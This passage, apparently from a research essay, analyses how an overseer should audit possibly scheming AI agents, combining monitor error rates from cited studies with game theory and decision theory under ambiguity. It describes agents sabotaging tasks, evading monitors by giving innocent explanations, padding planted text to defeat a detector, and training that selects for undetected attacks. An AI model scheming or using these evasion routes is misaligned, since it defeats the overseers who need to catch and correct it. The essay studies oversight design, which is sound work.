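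The monitor nevertheless greatly reduces the cost of hedging. At a cost of 50, auditing every action would be a waste even if m were 1%. Compared with doing nothing, reviewing only the alerts costs about 0.05 more per action if m is 0.05% and saves about 8.5 if m is 1%. Reviewing alerts therefore breaks even when the probability that m is 1%, rather than 0.05%, is just below 0.6%.

To move the threshold, the overseer needs a monitor that gives graded scores. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, compared answer formats using partial AUROC, which here is the average catch rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. One model reached about 0.27 with yes-or-no answers and 0.905 with suspicion scores from 1 to 10.

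### Measured error rates

Storf and colleagues also ran the most direct test of monitors for scheming. They collected 7,500 runs of AI agents working on real tasks in isolated computer environments. In half of them, the researchers had secretly given the agent a harmful side task, such as leaking data or disabling a log, and an automatic check confirmed that the agent completed it. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

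A simple search over prompts and models produced two monitors, which scored 0.853 and 0.866 on these runs. Most attempts at heavier tuning brought no significant gain.

The catch rate can't fall as the false alarm rate rises, so a monitor's average catch rate over false alarm rates limits its catch rate at each one, though it doesn't determine it. A monitor with an average of 0.866 must catch at least 73% of scheming runs at a false alarm rate of 10%. At a rate of 1% it can catch at most 91%, somewhat worse than the example monitor's 95%. With a base rate of 0.05% and a false alarm rate of 10%, at most one alert in 200 would be right.

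Half of the test set was scheming, which is useful for comparing monitors but unlike any plausible deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found the same practice in a related field, the monitoring of agents that an outsider has hijacked by planting instructions in material the agent reads. In the eleven evaluations it examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

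They tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's goal. With one open model behind it, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. *StepShield* (2026) reports better figures for its best monitor of rogue agents, which caught 95.4% with false alarms at 5.6%. The table applies these rates to three base rates:

| Monitor | Alerts that are right at a base rate of 8% | At 2% | At 0.05% |
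|---|---|---|---|
| Example monitor (95%, 1%) | 89% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Best monitor in *StepShield* (95.4%, 5.6%) | 60% | 26% | 0.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, tested by Abbasi and colleagues (90%, 17.3%) | 31% | 9.6% | 0.3% |

Even at the base rate in the 8% column, no model tested in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) met both of its targets for a monitor, which were to miss no more than 25% of unethical cases and to be right in at least 70% of its alerts. *PreAct-Bench* took the 8% from the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

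A low share of correct alerts doesn't make a monitor useless if reviews are cheap. The next table puts AlignmentCheck's error rates into the two-type game, with audits at 1 and the monitor itself free:

| Policy | Loss if m is 0.05% | Loss if m is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.5 | 10 |
| Audit only the alerts | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Audit everything | 1 | 1 |
| Audit only the alerts, if the monitor catches 20% of attacks instead of 90% | 0.57 | 8.17 |

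In both columns, auditing the alerts beats running no audits, so the overseer loses nothing by hedging this way. Auditing everything instead would leave the overseer 0.78 worse off if m is 0.05% and only 0.18 better off if m is 1%. The probability that m is 1% must now reach 81% for full auditing to break even, up from 5.3%. In this game, a mediocre monitor protects the overseer from a wrong prior about as well as auditing everything does.

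However, the last row shows that the overseer no longer needs to know m precisely but now needs to know how often the monitor would catch this particular AI, which is also uncertain. If the true catch rate is 20%, the overseer loses most of the protection.

The catch rate against a capable schemer may well be lower than in tests. Abbasi and colleagues assumed an attacker that doesn't adapt to the monitor. When they padded the planted text with 1,200 extra characters, the catch rate of one trained detector fell from 77% to 3%, because the detector relied heavily on the length of what the agent read. AlignmentCheck doesn't read that text, so padding wouldn't affect it, but other tricks might.

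Storf and colleagues saw monitors fail when agents disclosed a suspicious action and gave an innocent explanation for it. In a smaller experiment with a single open model as the monitor, the tuned versions scored at least 0.98 on command-line tasks, but only 0.66 to 0.79 where the agent could edit the code that ran or evaluated AI models, which is where a schemer would have the most to gain.

Reviewers' time can also limit the catch rate. If attacks were very rare, AlignmentCheck would flag about 173 of every 1,000 runs. A team with time to review only 10 of those alerts, chosen at random, would see about one in 17, and the effective catch rate would drop from 90% to about 5%. Reviewing the highest scores first would help if the scores rank this AI's attacks above honest mistakes.

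### Experiments with robust patrols

Security researchers have measured more directly how much a defender loses by being robust, but for a different kind of error. In their work, the defender knows that an attacker exists but is unsure what it wants.

In the interval method that Kiekintveld and colleagues published in 2013, the defender knows only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. For each allocation of guards, the defender works out which targets could be the attacker's best choice for some payoffs within those ranges. The defender then picks the allocation with the best guaranteed result over those targets.

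A small example shows why hedging can increase a defender's expected loss. A defender has one guard for two targets and would lose 10 from a successful attack on target 1 and 20 from one on target 2. The defender's best estimate is that the attacker values both targets at 15. If that estimate is exactly right, the defender can guard each target about half the time, with target 2 guarded slightly more often. The attacker then attacks target 1, and the defender loses about 5 on average.

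If the attacker values target 2 slightly more, it attacks there and the defender loses 10. If each value could instead be anywhere from 13.5 to 16.5, the interval method guards target 2 just over 55% of the time. Target 1 is then the attacker's best choice throughout the range, and the defender loses at most about 5.5. Hedging adds 0.5 to the loss if the attacker would have chosen target 1 anyway and reduces it by up to 4.5 if not, so the break-even probability is 10%. If the ranges run from 10 to 20, the maximum loss is 6.7, which the defender could guarantee with no information about the attacker.

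Kiekintveld and colleagues ran this comparison on 200 random games, where the defender lost between 10 and 20 and the attacker gained between 10 and 20 if an attack succeeded. They first solved each game as if the payoffs were exact, then solved it again with the interval method, using wider and wider payoff ranges. They scored the policies against an attacker whose payoffs exactly matched the estimates and against one that always hit the target worst for the defender.

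The robust policies did slightly worse when the estimates were right, a loss the researchers call the price of robustness. The policies did better against the worst-case attacker, most clearly when the ranges were wide. The paper plots these differences but doesn't state their sizes, so it supports the claim that hedging sacrificed little performance in these games but doesn't give a break-even probability.

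A second set of experiments used 300 games of each of three kinds and drew the attacker's payoffs from a distribution. It compared the interval method with an algorithm that sampled thousands of attacker types from that distribution, an older robust method, and a defender that treated the average payoffs as exact. That defender did poorly in every case, as it had in the 2011 experiments. The interval method did best when payoffs were uniformly distributed, and only slightly worse than sampling when they followed a bell curve. But the researchers kept the best of eight interval widths for each setting, as they had with the margin in 2011.

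Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, considered defenders that are wrong about several things at once. The attacker's payoffs may differ from the estimates, the guards may not carry out the plan exactly, the attacker may misjudge how well a target is guarded, and it may not always choose its best option. Earlier robust methods each dealt with only one part of this problem. Their algorithm finds the policy with the best worst-case result when all these errors can occur together.

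The main test used 500 random games, with rewards from 1 to 10 and penalties from −10 to −1. In games with six targets and low uncertainty, the new method's average worst-case payoff was 0.19. The average was −0.06 for the interval method, −0.26 for a method designed for errors in carrying out and observing the plan, and −0.97 for a method designed for imperfectly rational attackers. The researchers had tuned the interval and error methods to do as well as possible. In a test with 80 targets and a rational attacker, a faster version of the new method got −2.06, compared with about −2.8 for the two tuned methods.

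So a defender can hedge carefully against one error and remain exposed to the others. Similarly, an overseer that widened its range for m, but took the monitor's catch rate and the AI's knowledge of the audit rate as given, would still be exposed to errors in those two assumptions.

Nguyen and colleagues compared robust methods only with each other, and only on worst-case payoffs. They show a benefit of hedging but don't report how much the new method loses when the original model is right. The only drawback they report is computing time. Their exact algorithm took 85 seconds with nine targets, while the approximate versions took less than a second.

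In both papers, the attacker is always present, so neither design includes the loss from guarding against an attacker that probably doesn't exist. For an overseer of AI, that is the main loss from hedging.

### Costs without a measured price

An overseer would lack several of the real values needed to calculate H/(H + S), including the cost of a review. Storf and colleagues focused on low false alarm rates because reviewers would otherwise get more alerts than they could handle, and Abbasi and colleagues count alerts per 1,000 sessions, but neither estimates the cost of investigating an alert. If a review took ten minutes, a false alarm rate of 1% over a million harmless sessions would take reviewers about 1,700 hours, and a rate of 17.3% would take about 29,000.

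The calculations above also assume that the reviewer recognises every real attack the monitor flags. A reviewer who has just dismissed several hundred false alerts may miss one, and the combined catch rate of monitor and reviewer would then be lower than the monitor's own.

Audits that require approval before an action also delay useful work, and false alarms can block it. The running example includes all of this in its audit cost of 1. The true ratio of audit cost to attack damage could be far from one in a thousand, and the first table in this section shows how strongly the break-even probability depends on that ratio.

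In the two-class example, a developer would also need to know how much accidental harm an hour of review prevents in each class to work out what it gives up by moving reviewers from coding to office work. It could estimate this by randomly varying the audit rate across similar tasks and comparing the accidents that follow.

No comparable experiment has measured the catch rate against real scheming. Storf and colleagues had to instruct their agents to misbehave because frontier models rarely scheme on their own. They also excluded about 49% of the runs with a side task, because the agent hadn't completed it and they couldn't tell whether it had tried. The measured rates therefore apply to sabotage that the agents were told to commit and that succeeded. A model that chose when to attack might do so far less often, which would lower the base rate, and hide the attack better, which would lower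 the catch rate.

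## Whether doubt about the prior is a reason to hedge

An overseer that knew the resources each audit would take would still have to decide how to handle doubt about its prior. A Bayesian treats doubt about which prior is right as one more uncertainty to average over. Others think it justifies more protection than averaging would justify. Most of the arguments come from economists and decision theorists who weren't writing about AI.

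### Averaging over priors

Suppose an overseer in the two-type game gives a 90% chance to a prior on which m, the share of determined AIs, is 0.05%, and a 10% chance to one on which m is 1%. Because expected loss is linear in m, averaging the losses under the two priors gives the same result as calculating the loss once, at the average value of m:

0.9 · 0.05% + 0.1 · 1% = 0.145%.

This is above the 0.1% threshold, so the overseer should audit everything, even though it thinks the prior that calls for no audits is nine times as likely as the other. The 5.3% break-even point in the hedging calculation is the same rule in another form.

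Much apparent caution is ordinary averaging of this kind. Estimates of a rare risk often differ by factors of ten, and the largest dominates the average. An overseer that gave equal chances to 0.0005%, 0.005%, 0.05% and 0.5% would get an average of about 0.139%, with nine tenths of it coming from the 0.5% figure. It would audit everything, although it would audit nothing if it knew that any one of the three lower figures was correct.

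Averaging over the priors and planning for the worst one lead to different policies when audits cost more. At 5 per audit, a Bayesian overseer with the 90–10 split expects to lose 1.45 per action with no audits and 5 with full audits, so it audits nothing. An overseer that considers only the worse prior expects to lose 10 with no audits and 5 with full audits, so it audits everything. By the Bayesian's estimate, this wastes 3.55 per action. The two overseers choose different policies only when an audit costs between 1.45 and 10.

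### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known case against averaging comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In one version of his thought experiment, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and each of these bets pays 10 if it wins:

| Bet | Lowest possible chance of winning | Highest possible chance |
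|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer a bet on "black" to a bet on "red", and also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. No single set of probabilities can produce both preferences, because the first requires black to be likelier than red and the second requires red to be likelier than black.

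The choices break the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Leonard Savage's 1954 Bayesian theory. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. "Black" and "red" both pay nothing on yellow. Making both pay 10 on yellow turns them into the other pair of bets, and people's preference flips.

Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly. He described people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, without expecting the worst. An overseer that hedges with a small contamination set does much the same. In a survey of the field, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world, though that alone doesn't make it a good rule for an overseer.

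### Axioms for the worst prior

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this kind of caution a formal foundation. They depart from Bayesian theory by weakening its independence axiom. That axiom requires someone who prefers option f to option g also to prefer a lottery between f and any third option h to a lottery with the same odds between g and h. Their version, certainty-independence, requires this only when h is equally good whatever the unknown facts turn out to be.

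Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the axiom because a third option can act as a hedge. Neither a bet on red nor a bet on yellow guarantees any chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a one in three chance, whatever the mix of red and yellow balls. A Bayesian who thinks red and yellow equally likely gains nothing from the coin. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's second distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

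They prove that these two axioms, together with some standard ones, hold exactly when a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. A distributionally robust policy is based on this rule. The theorem shows that the rule is internally consistent, but the overseer still has to decide which priors belong in the set.

### The smooth model

In the urn and in the audit game, the worst-prior rule ignores how plausible each prior in the set is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a middle course that keeps those weights. Their decision maker ranks an option f by

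E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

The inner average is the expected utility of f under one candidate prior π. The function φ then transforms this value, and the outer average weights the results by μ, the probabilities assigned to the candidate priors. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to Bayesian averaging. If φ is concave, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the worst-prior rule is the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

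For the overseer with the 90–10 split and an audit price of 5, one way to apply the model is to raise the expected loss under each prior to some power before averaging:

| What the overseer minimises | Audit rate |
|---|---|
| Average expected loss | 0% |
| Average of the squares | 14% |
| Average of the cubes | 48% |
| Average of the tenth powers | 88% |
| Expected loss under the worse prior | 100% |

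The model separates what the overseer believes, μ, from how much it dislikes not knowing, φ. Two overseers can then find out whether they disagree about the evidence or only about how cautious to be. But the formula doesn't determine whether φ should use squares or cubes, so the choice of φ needs a separate justification.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give newer axioms for the smooth model. They study a special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Data could reveal m only if there were a way to verify each system's type.

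### Reversed plans and refused information

Hedging can look sensible in a single choice but lead to poor decisions when evidence arrives in stages. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue from such cases that the choices people often make in Ellsberg's examples aren't rational.

Take a person who prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and who then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If she updates every prior in her set, the chance of black is now between one third and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds. By the worst-prior rule she should now bet on black, so she abandons her plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that each way of coping with this reversal is bad:

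- If she doesn't foresee it, she may pay a fee to follow her plan, then change her mind and end up with a bet she could have had for free.
- If she does foresee it, she may refuse free information so that she can't act on it.
- If she forces herself to keep to her plans, costs she can no longer recover affect her choices. Suppose she can pay 3 in advance to make yellow pay 10 instead of nothing. Her best plan is to bet on red if she pays and on black if she doesn't. Once she knows the ball isn't yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases except for the 3 already spent, yet she chooses differently.

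An overseer can face the same problem. Suppose an audit adds 5 to the overseer's loss, and the overseer knows that m is exactly 0.4%. Running no audits then has an expected loss of 4 and is the best policy. Half of all systems have a certain quirk, which the overseer can check for without adding to its loss. But the overseer doesn't know whether all determined AIs have the quirk or none do.

If the system has the quirk, the chance that it is determined is 0.8% on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second. If it lacks the quirk, these figures swap. Either way, the worst case is 0.8%, with an expected loss of 8 without audits, so the overseer audits everything and loses 5. It can work this out beforehand, so it would accept an extra loss of up to 1 per action to avoid checking for the quirk. A Bayesian who considers the two hypotheses equally likely still estimates 0.4% after the check, so continues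 to run no audits.

The worst-prior rule has a serious flaw as a rule for overseeing AI. It can make an overseer prefer not to collect evidence whose meaning is unclear, which includes much of the evidence about a model's motives.

### The replies

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts that such reversals happen but denies that they are irrational. A theory can fully have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it makes choices depend only on what can still happen, and it guarantees that people keep to their plans.

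Siniscalchi explains the refusal of information as a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment. If a person could bind herself to a plan in advance, information could never hurt her, because she could always plan to ignore it. In the quirk example, an overseer that could commit to running no audits, whatever the check showed, would lose nothing by checking.

The monitoring game already assumes that the overseer can commit to an audit rate, so this reply suits the overseer better than most decision makers. But keeping the commitment means leaving the AI unaudited after the check, even though the overseer's own rule then gives a worst expected loss of 8 without audits and 5 with them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes is fighting a physical urge, whereas someone who dislikes her own way of reasoning about uncertainty can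 change it. Siniscalchi answers that such a person has already had the chance to reconsider, and that no objective line separates legitimate urges from illegitimate ones.

Epstein and Schneider propose another remedy, which permits only sets of priors that can't cause reversals when a given piece of information arrives. In the quirk example, such a set would have to allow a probability of 0.8% for systems with the quirk and 0.8% for systems without it at the same time. The overseer would then keep to its plans, but only by ignoring its knowledge that m is 0.4%. It would plan for an m of 0.8% and audit everything from the start.

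Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that it can be irrational to act as a Bayesian. They imagine a health official deciding whether to give newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, with unknown probabilities. The official could satisfy Savage's axioms by picking probabilities arbitrarily and acting on them, but could hardly defend the decision to bereaved parents. Gilboa and his coauthors concede that the worst-prior rule breaks an axiom that seems "eminently rational". In their view, rationality requires both consistent choices and justified beliefs, and sometimes no option meets both requirements.

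This objection applies to the 10% weight that the overseer gave to an m of 1%. At an audit price of 5, the break-even weight for full audits is about 47%. An overseer with no good reason to prefer 10% to 50% has a consistent but poorly justified policy. But a hedger has the same problem when choosing a set of priors.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that distaste for ambiguity alone can't justify Ellsberg's choices. He argues that a rational person should look for choices that don't depend on favouring one reasonable prior over another. His example extends Pascal's wager to many rival gods, each of which rewards only its own followers. Following one faith makes sense only if its god has at least a 5% chance of existing. If there are more than 20 faiths with the same evidence for each, their gods can't all reach 5%, so picking one faith means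 favouring it for no reason. Nehring concludes that a secular life is the robust choice.

An overseer faces a similar choice if it has dozens of equally well-supported theories of how an AI might misbehave, each requiring its own expensive safeguard. Building the safeguard for only one theory would favour that theory arbitrarily. Nehring accepts that robust choices depend on which options are available. Minimax regret shares this property, which many theorists consider a defect.

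### When the policy changes the distribution

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment as a sensible habit misapplied. Outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds. Nobody can change the odds of a fixed urn, so the habit is a mistake there.

They support this with a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, which tested people's attitudes to ambiguity and whether they could reduce a two-stage lottery to a single set of odds by multiplying probabilities. Among those who could, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who couldn't were averse to it. This fits the idea of a misapplied habit, although a correlation in one experiment doesn't show that the habit causes the choices.

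If someone really can change the odds, caution is good strategy and doesn't require any aversion to ambiguity. An overseer therefore has to ask whether the distribution of types depends on its own audit rate. There are several ways it might:

- People who want to do harm could bring compromised systems to whichever setting has the fewest audits.
- A developer that keeps the best-scoring of several trained models could end up keeping the ones that cheated, if nobody audited their work.
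- Training could reinforce misbehaviour that escapes audits, as in Agarwal and colleagues' model.

Unlike deterrence, this changes the mix of types, and the change may outlast the policy. If a period of light auditing produced more determined AIs, later audits could stop their attacks but wouldn't change their goals.

To see what this does to the two-type game, return to an audit cost of 1. Suppose that m is 0.05% if the overseer audits everything and rises in a straight line to 0.15% if it audits nothing. These numbers are invented, and how strongly m depends on audits in real training is an open question. Then m(x) = 0.05% + 0.1% · (1 − x), and the expected loss is

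x + 1,000 · m(x) · (1 − x) = x + 0.5(1 − x) + (1 − x)².

| Audit rate | Resulting m | Expected loss | Best policy if m stayed at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% | 1.5 | Audit everything |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1 | Any rate |
| 75% | 0.075% | 0.94 | Audit nothing |
| 100% | 0.05% | 1 | Audit nothing |

The squared term makes 75% the best audit rate, although no fixed value of m would make it the only best rate. An overseer that treats m as fixed can make serious mistakes even with perfect measurements. If it audits everything, it correctly finds that m is 0.05%, stops auditing and expects to lose 0.5 per action, but it loses 1.5 because m rises to 0.15%. When it measures the higher m, it returns to full audits, m falls and the cycle repeats.

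The averaging argument fails here because it compares all policies under the same distribution, and now each policy has its own. A Bayesian can repair the argument by assigning probabilities to different curves for m(x) instead of different values of m. Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that m stays at 0.05% whatever the audit rate, and thinks there is a 10% chance that m would rise to 1.05% without audits. The average of these two curves is the one in the table, so 75% is again the best rate. If the overseer considered only the first curve, the best rate would be zero.

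So a Bayesian can have a strategic reason to audit more than current estimates of m suggest. The worst-prior rule guards against an imaginary opponent, while the strategic argument depends on how far real people or a real training process could move m. An overseer can investigate that, but not how much it ought to dislike ambiguity.

The same reasoning can also count against audits. If developers keep only the systems that pass, they may select for AIs whose attacks the audits miss. If full auditing raised the share of such AIs by 0.2 percentage points, it would add 2 to the expected loss per action, twice the cost of the audit. An overseer that audited everything as a hedge against a high m would then be worse off than it expected.

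### What would change either side's mind

A developer could test whether m depends on the audit rate by training many small models identically except for how often it audits them, then measuring what share at each rate still attack when an audit is almost certain. If the share is the same at every rate, averaging over fixed values of m would be enough. If it falls as audits increase, the overseer would need to estimate how m changes with the audit rate. The developer would also have to plant attacks that audits can't detect and reward the models for finding them, or it might mistake better concealment for better behaviour. Results from small models might not carry over to larger ones.

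Forecasting records are evidence about whether a Bayesian's weights are arbitrary. If probability forecasts of AI incidents proved well calibrated, Gilboa and colleagues would have less reason to object to similar estimates of m. If some experts gave weights above 47% and equally informed experts gave weights below it, or if experts changed their weights when the question was reworded, a Bayesian policy at an audit price of 5 would be hard to defend.

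Because of Siniscalchi's three-way trade-off, no theorem can show that the worst-prior rule always avoids reversals. A narrower theorem could still help by showing that, for the kinds of evidence overseers usually get, a set of priors can avoid reversals without becoming much larger than the evidence warrants. In the quirk example, avoiding reversals meant doubling m.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a test of rationality that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 2001. Under this test, a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone has explained its consequences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's case would be weaker if people who handle probabilities correctly kept making Ellsberg's choices after seeing how those choices can lead them to reverse a plan or pay to avoid information.
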